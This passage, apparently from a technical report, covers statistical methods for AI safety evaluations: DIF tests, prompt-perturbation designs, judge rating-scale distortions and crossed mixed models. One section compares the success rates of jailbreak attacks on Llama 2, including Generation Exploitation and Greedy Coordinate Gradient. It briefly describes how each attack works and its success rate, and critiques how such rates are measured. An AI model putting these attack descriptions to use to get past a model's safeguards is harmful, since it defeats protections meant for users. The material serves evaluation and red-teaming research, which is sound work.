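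A developer can limit the crossed design to some of the prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts and a DIF test flags 40 of them. Regrading 40 models' replies to the flagged prompts, with two replies per prompt, two versions of the request and three judges, takes 19,200 calls, about a sixth of the number in Sunkavalli's study. A random sample of unflagged prompts is worth adding, because a judge's error can also hide real DIF by canceling it out.

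## Invariance tests and prompt perturbation compared

A perturbation study is a way to collect data and an invariance test is a way to analyse it, so a researcher can use either alone. For example, a researcher can count flips without fitting an item model, or test for DIF between two developers' models without running an experiment. Adding a feature to a set of prompts, sending both versions to many models and fitting an item model to the responses combines the two methods and gives most of the benefits of both.

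### What an item model adds

An invariance test can identify which prompts a feature affects, whereas an overall flip rate can't. A perturbation study with enough repeats can also report results prompt by prompt, which reduces this advantage. Identifying the affected prompts also doesn't explain why the feature affects them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* compared the content of benchmark questions that had strong DIF between model families with that of other questions. Two language models labelled the questions on ten yes-or-no features without knowing which had DIF, and no feature reliably distinguished the two sets. The largest difference, in the share of questions that involved space or time, was 9.6 percentage points by one model's labels and 0.8 by the other's.

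The test can also distinguish a general shift from shifts on particular prompts. The ten-prompt example showed that an average can't do this. If four prompts in a translated test have shifted, the developer should check those four translations. If a data format makes models less cautious on every prompt, the developer should train the models further.

Item models also express effects in logits, which makes results from different sets of prompts easier to compare. If one laboratory tested models on 100 borderline prompts and another used 100 blatantly harmful ones, their refusal rates would differ even if the models were equally cautious. An item model subtracts each prompt's difficulty, so it can put both groups of models on one scale, provided that the two tests share some prompts or models that behave the same way in both.

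### The same shift at different refusal rates

The next table shows what happens when a feature lowers the logit of refusal by exactly 1.

| Refusal rate without the feature | Refusal rate with it | Fall in percentage points | Harmful replies multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 98% | 95% | 3 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 77% | 13 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4% | 6 | 1.1 |

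A study of borderline prompts would report a 23-point effect and a study of blatant ones a 3-point effect, although the feature acts equally strongly in both. The feature makes harmful replies to the blatant prompts 2.6 times as common, but a reader who sees only the 3-point effect might think it hardly matters there. Equal changes in points can also represent very different shifts in logits, since a fall from 50% to 47% is a shift of 0.12 logits and a fall from 98% to 95% is a shift of almost 1.

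Converting overall refusal rates to logits doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the models refuse a prompt 88% of the time and the other half 12%, so the overall rate is 50%. If every model's logit falls by 1, the two rates become 73% and 5%, and the overall rate becomes 39%, a fall of only 0.45 in logits. The more the models and prompts vary, the more the overall rate understates the shift, so the analysis has to estimate the shift within each combination of model and prompt.

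A feature may not shift the logit equally for every prompt. Suppose a feature makes a model ignore its safety training on 10% of runs, whatever the request. Refusals then fall from 80% to 72% on borderline prompts, a shift of 0.44 logits. Applying that shift to prompts with a 98% refusal rate would predict harmful replies 3% of the time, but the true rate would be 12%. Researchers studying a feature's effect on responses to the most dangerous requests should therefore test some of those requests directly.

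### False bias on rating scales

Judges' ratings have the same distortion, because scores can't go beyond the ends of the scale. The distortion matters most when researchers ask whether a feature affects two groups differently. They often answer this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's average change from the other's.

Suppose a judge scores the safety of replies from two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, from 1 to 5. It rates each reply on a continuous scale, and cut-offs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 logits convert that rating into a score. Alder's replies are safer than Birch's. Adding an apology raises the rating of every reply by 1 logit, whichever developer wrote it.

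| Developer | Impression, plain | Impression, apology | Average score, plain | Average score, apology | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 3 | 4.33 | 4.70 | 0.37 |
| Birch | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.74 |

The judge treats Birch's and Alder's apologies identically, but Alder's scores rose less because they were already closer to the top of the scale. The resulting difference-in-differences of 0.37 points wrongly suggests that the judge rewards Birch's apologies twice as much as Alder's. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the false result more statistically significant.

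*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows that results can depend heavily on how often a judge model uses the lowest grade. Its pre-registered tests compare scores in treatment and control conversations for eight models on three dimensions, giving 24 effects. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29, while the other gave them 1.21 because it rarely used the lowest grade, 0. Only one effect was negative with the first judge, but eight were with the second, including all six for the two Claude models. The two judges still ranked the eight models almost identically.

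*CoMPASS* describes this as a floor effect. That explains why effects shrank, but probably not all of the reversals. Merging the two lowest grades can't reverse an effect if the treatment raises scores across the whole range. Some of the negative results may be noise, or the second judge may have applied different standards to the two kinds of conversation. *CoMPASS* suggests that the judge may have applied one clause of the instructions too broadly.

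An ordinal latent model would avoid the error in the invented example. It estimates both the cut-offs and the shift in the underlying impression, so it would find a shift of 1 for both developers and no difference between them. Social scientists have reached similar conclusions about surveys. Yamauchi (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, argues that the usual method's assumption of linearity is inappropriate for answers on an agreement scale, and proposes a method for ordinal data. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, express the effect as changes in the probability of each response, which are easier to interpret than a shift in logits. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend logit models.

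The latent model assumes, among other things, that the judge's impressions are equally variable in both groups. If impressions of Birch's replies varied twice as much, the same improvement would appear as a shift of only 0.5 logits for Birch, and the model would produce a false difference in the other direction. The cut-offs may also differ between groups, as in a failure of scalar invariance. And if a judge never gives a 0, no model can use its scores to detect changes between what another judge would score 0 and 1.

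Simple checks can show whether the ends of the scale matter. In a survey experiment with people, *The As-If Machine* (2026) compares ordinary estimates with those from a Tobit model, which treats a top score as meaning "at least this much". In its second study, the treatment raised the share of top scores by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In its first study, the treatment barely changed the share of top scores on the two questions reported in detail, and the two sets of estimates were nearly the same.

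Another check is to look only at scores with room to move. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether an earlier score in the prompt changes a judge's own score. Downward shifts were larger near the top of the five-point scale, as one would expect if the ceiling were responsible. But scores away from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling can't explain the whole effect.

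This problem may also affect a result from Xu and colleagues. They found that negative cues, such as a label attributing an answer to an outdated model, lowered scores much more than positive cues raised them. They link this to patterns in the judges' internal activity. But the original answers came from capable models, and if their scores were already near 10 out of 10, positive cues could not have raised them much.

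Even the choice of rating scale can shift a judge's scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, using three levels of detail in the instructions and four rating scales. They converted all scores to a 1-to-7 range and compared them with human ratings. Changing only the scale moved the average error by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint. An ordinal model could allow for this by estimating separate cut-offs for each scale.

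### What the experimenter's control adds

The main strength of a perturbation study is that the experimenter decides which inputs have the feature. The same model can answer both versions of a prompt, so the experimenter can attribute a shift in its answers to the change. A comparison of developers doesn't allow this, because an experimenter can't assign a model to a different developer. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* adjusted for differences in ability between model families in two ways, but acknowledges that both adjustments may be incomplete.

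DIF tests have this weakness only when they compare observed groups. If an experimenter translates prompts and gives both versions to the same models, a DIF test on the responses has the same causal basis as a flip rate.

The causal conclusion applies to whatever the experimenter changed, which may not be what they intended to change. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of true and false answers in Turkish and English that researchers made to test judges. A length limit accidentally cut one model's false answers to a few words, and these truncated answers produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. The researchers could have found the mistake by reading a sample of the answers, but not by collecting more data.

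Errors by the judge that scores the replies can also distort the effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that a judge's bias cancels in a comparison of two versions only if it is the same for both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. The judge's ordinary errors reduce the measured gain to 1.7 points. The judge also recognises 3 percentage points fewer of the good replies in the changed version, which lowers the measured pass rate by another 1.95 points. The measured effect is therefore −0.25 points, a slight decline.

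A perturbation study also works with a single model and requires no trait or anchors, but its results may soon be out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. A model called by the same name a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The successors of retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form differed. Researchers should therefore run both versions of a prompt at the same time and record the date and model version.

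Results can also depend on the wording around the feature. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes, each in five equivalent wordings, at temperature zero. The answer changed across wordings for 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs. A fairer comparison used three answers per pair in each condition. Answers changed for 10.5% of pairs across three wordings and for 6.3% across three identical calls, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have appeared without any change in wording.

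Gan and colleagues also compared ways to allocate 200 responses per model. Using one template for all of them gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, measured against the average over 360 templates that also varied the task, role and tone. Spreading the responses at random over the templates gave an error of 1.9 points. A single template can therefore be very unrepresentative, though the 360-template average isn't necessarily the true level of bias.

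### When attack success rates are comparable

Safety researchers often compare attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

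One of their examples comes from a study of attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings used to sample replies, had a success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had a success rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per prompt and used the one that looked most harmful, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient generated only one. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time.

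Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the settings by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 prompts at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. In another test, they sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered prompts 50 times and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. An earlier study reported an 88% success rate on that model for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, but it used a different judge.

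An item model wouldn't make these rates comparable. Going from one attempt to 392 raises the logit of success by about 8.5 on a prompt where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but by only about 6 where it succeeds 0.01% of the time. A DIF test would therefore flag prompts even though the model's behaviour had not changed. Giving each method the same number of attempts solves this, and a paired perturbation study does so by design.

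The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the prompts. One published set of supposedly harmful prompts includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from the set's category on political activities. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

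The judge can also make measurement fail, as in the earlier example where it missed more unsafe replies in Thai than in English. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

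Equal error rates across systems are a form of measurement invariance. They mean that, given whether a reply is really harmful, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which system wrote it. This is Meredith's definition, where the trait is whether the reply is harmful. People can label a sample of replies as harmful or not, so this is one of the few cases where researchers can test invariance without estimating the trait from the responses.

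Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. With so few errors, a difference that large would change the measured pass rate by only about 4 points, but it would matter much more in a safety task where the judge was 80% accurate.

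### One model for general and specific shifts

A crossed mixed model can analyse a perturbation experiment and estimate the general and prompt-specific shifts together. "Crossed" means that every model answers every prompt, and "mixed" means that some effects are fixed numbers while others are random draws from a distribution. The log-odds that model $m$ refuses prompt $i$ are

$$\theta_m - b_i + w_{mi} + x\,(\delta + d_m + g_i + v_{mi} + s_k)$$

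where $x$ is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ is the wording of the feature.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_m$ | The model's caution on plain prompts |
| $b_i$ | The prompt's difficulty without the feature |
| $w_{mi}$ | How unusually likely this model is to refuse this prompt in either version |
| $\delta$ | The average shift that the feature causes |
| $d_m$ | How this model's shift differs from the average |
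| $g_i$ | How this prompt's shift differs from the average |
| $v_{mi}$ | A further difference specific to this model and prompt |
| $s_k$ | How the shift differs for this wording of the feature |

Without the feature and $w_{mi}$, this is the Rasch model. $g_i$ is the prompt's DIF relative to the average shift. Because the plain prompts fix each model's caution, the experiment needs no anchors, and the total shift for a prompt is $\delta + g_i$.

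The random slopes $d_m$, $g_i$ and $s_k$ are easy to omit, which can produce false confidence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests whether ten judge models favour their own work. Its first analysis assumed that all ten had the same degree of self-preference. When the researchers let it vary between judges, the average estimates did not change, but the standard errors grew and no average was statistically significant. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63, which was large relative to the averages. The data therefore don't show that judges in general favour their own work, though some may well do so.

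Researchers already use related statistical models for judges' scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models both human and machine judgments through an underlying score, and lets the machine's deviations depend on features of the text. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the effects of the grader and the graded item in a single model. Katoch and colleagues also account for the order and length of the answers, and combine scores and pairwise choices in one analysis.

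### A design for a refusal test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether asking for an answer in a structured data format makes models refuse less. The control prompts should contain an equally long request for ordinary prose, so that the two versions differ only in the format they ask for. The design might have:

- 200 harmful prompts that models refuse about 80% of the time
- 24 models, with no more than two from any developer
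- 10 wordings of the format request, each with a matching request for prose
- one response from each model to each prompt with each wording, in both versions.

This takes 96,000 responses, about a twentieth as many as the ten-language study. Researchers should use separate pilot runs to choose the prompts, because if they chose prompts for their refusal rates in the main data, those rates would tend to move back towards the average.

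With $M$ models, $I$ prompts, $K$ wordings and $R$ responses per model, prompt and version, the standard error of the average shift is approximately

$$SE(\hat{\delta}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_v^2 + 2/(p(1-p)R)}{MI}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the matching term, and $p$ is the refusal rate. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.4 between models, 0.5 between prompts, 0.2 between wordings and 0.5 for the remaining differences, the standard error is 0.11 logits. An analysis that ignored these differences and treated every response as independent would give 0.016, about a seventh of the correct value.

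Doubling the number of models would reduce the 0.11 to about 0.09, but doubling the number of repeats would barely change it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt measures only sampling randomness, and that three phrasings are too few to estimate the variation between phrasings precisely. Models from the same developer may also respond similarly to the feature, so the analysis should include a term for the developer.

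The developer should fix the decision rule in advance. ETS's threshold for moderate DIF, 0.43 logits, is a reasonable choice for the smallest shift that matters. At a 98% refusal rate, a fall of that size raises harmful replies from 2% to 3%. If the 95% interval for $\delta$ excludes zero, the developer concludes that the format changes refusals on average. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.43 and 0.43, the developer concludes that any average effect is too small to matter. A small but real effect can meet both conditions. If neither condition is met, the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.11, at least one condition will always be met.

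*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows why a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. It retested a published finding that the answer format can reverse which demographic group a model favours. The interaction between format and group was close to zero, but its interval included a reversal as large as the published one. The estimate from ratings alone was more precise. It put the advantage for one group at 0.047 points, about half the published 0.090. The upper limit from the test for a negligible effect was 0.084, which only just rules out an effect as large as the published one.

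For individual prompts, the standard error of $g_i$ is about 0.25. The developer can flag a prompt as unusual if there is at least a 95% probability that $g_i$ is above 0.43, or at least a 95% probability that it is below −0.43. Because the mixed model pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, a prompt's raw difference from the average has to be at least 1 logit for the prompt to be flagged. The rule would catch about half of the prompts with a true difference of 1, and nearly all of those with a difference of 1.5. With the spread assumed here, it would flag about 15 of the 200 prompts. Applying the same rule to $\delta + g_i$ gives a separate list of prompts that the format affects at all, which is more useful for deciding what to fix.

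Two further checks would make the result more reliable. The first is to run 50 blatantly harmful prompts in the same way, which takes another 24,000 responses, and see whether the shift on borderline prompts predicts the change in harmful replies. The second is to have people label replies from both versions to test whether the judge recognises refusals equally well in each. Detecting a drop from 95% to 92% in the share of refusals it recognises, with 80% power, takes about 1,050 real refusals per version. If the judge grades harmfulness instead, the same mixed model works with a set of cut-offs for the grades.

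### Choosing a method

A developer interested in only one model doesn't need the other 23. Under the same assumptions, 4,000 responses from that model would measure its average shift with a standard error of about 0.11. They would not show which prompts were responsible, because the standard error for a single prompt would be about 1.1. Reducing that to 0.25 would take about 200 runs of each prompt in each version, or 80,000 responses in all. Testing many models identifies affected prompts with a similar number of responses, and it also shows whether the models share the effect.

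| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does a feature change one model's refusals? | Perturbation with repeats and several wordings |
| Which prompts does a feature affect across models? | Perturbation of every prompt, analysed with the crossed mixed model |
| Do equally cautious models from two developers treat a prompt differently? | A DIF test with well-supported anchors, which can't establish the cause |
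| Does a feature change what a judge's separate criteria measure? | Multi-group factor analysis of paired texts |
| Is one attack more effective than another? | The same prompts and number of attempts, with the judge's errors checked for each attack |

No published study has applied flip rates and a DIF test to the same safety judgments and checked which gave better results. The closest comparison is the held-out prediction test in the ten-language study, which compared an item model with simple averages, not with a perturbation analysis. A direct comparison would need prompts with known faults. For example, researchers could translate 200 prompts carefully, deliberately soften 20 of the translations, and send everything to the same models. They could then count how many of the 20 each method found, and how many of the other 180 it wrongly flagged, using the same number of responses. Repeating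 this with 120 softened prompts would test how well each method works when most of the items have changed.
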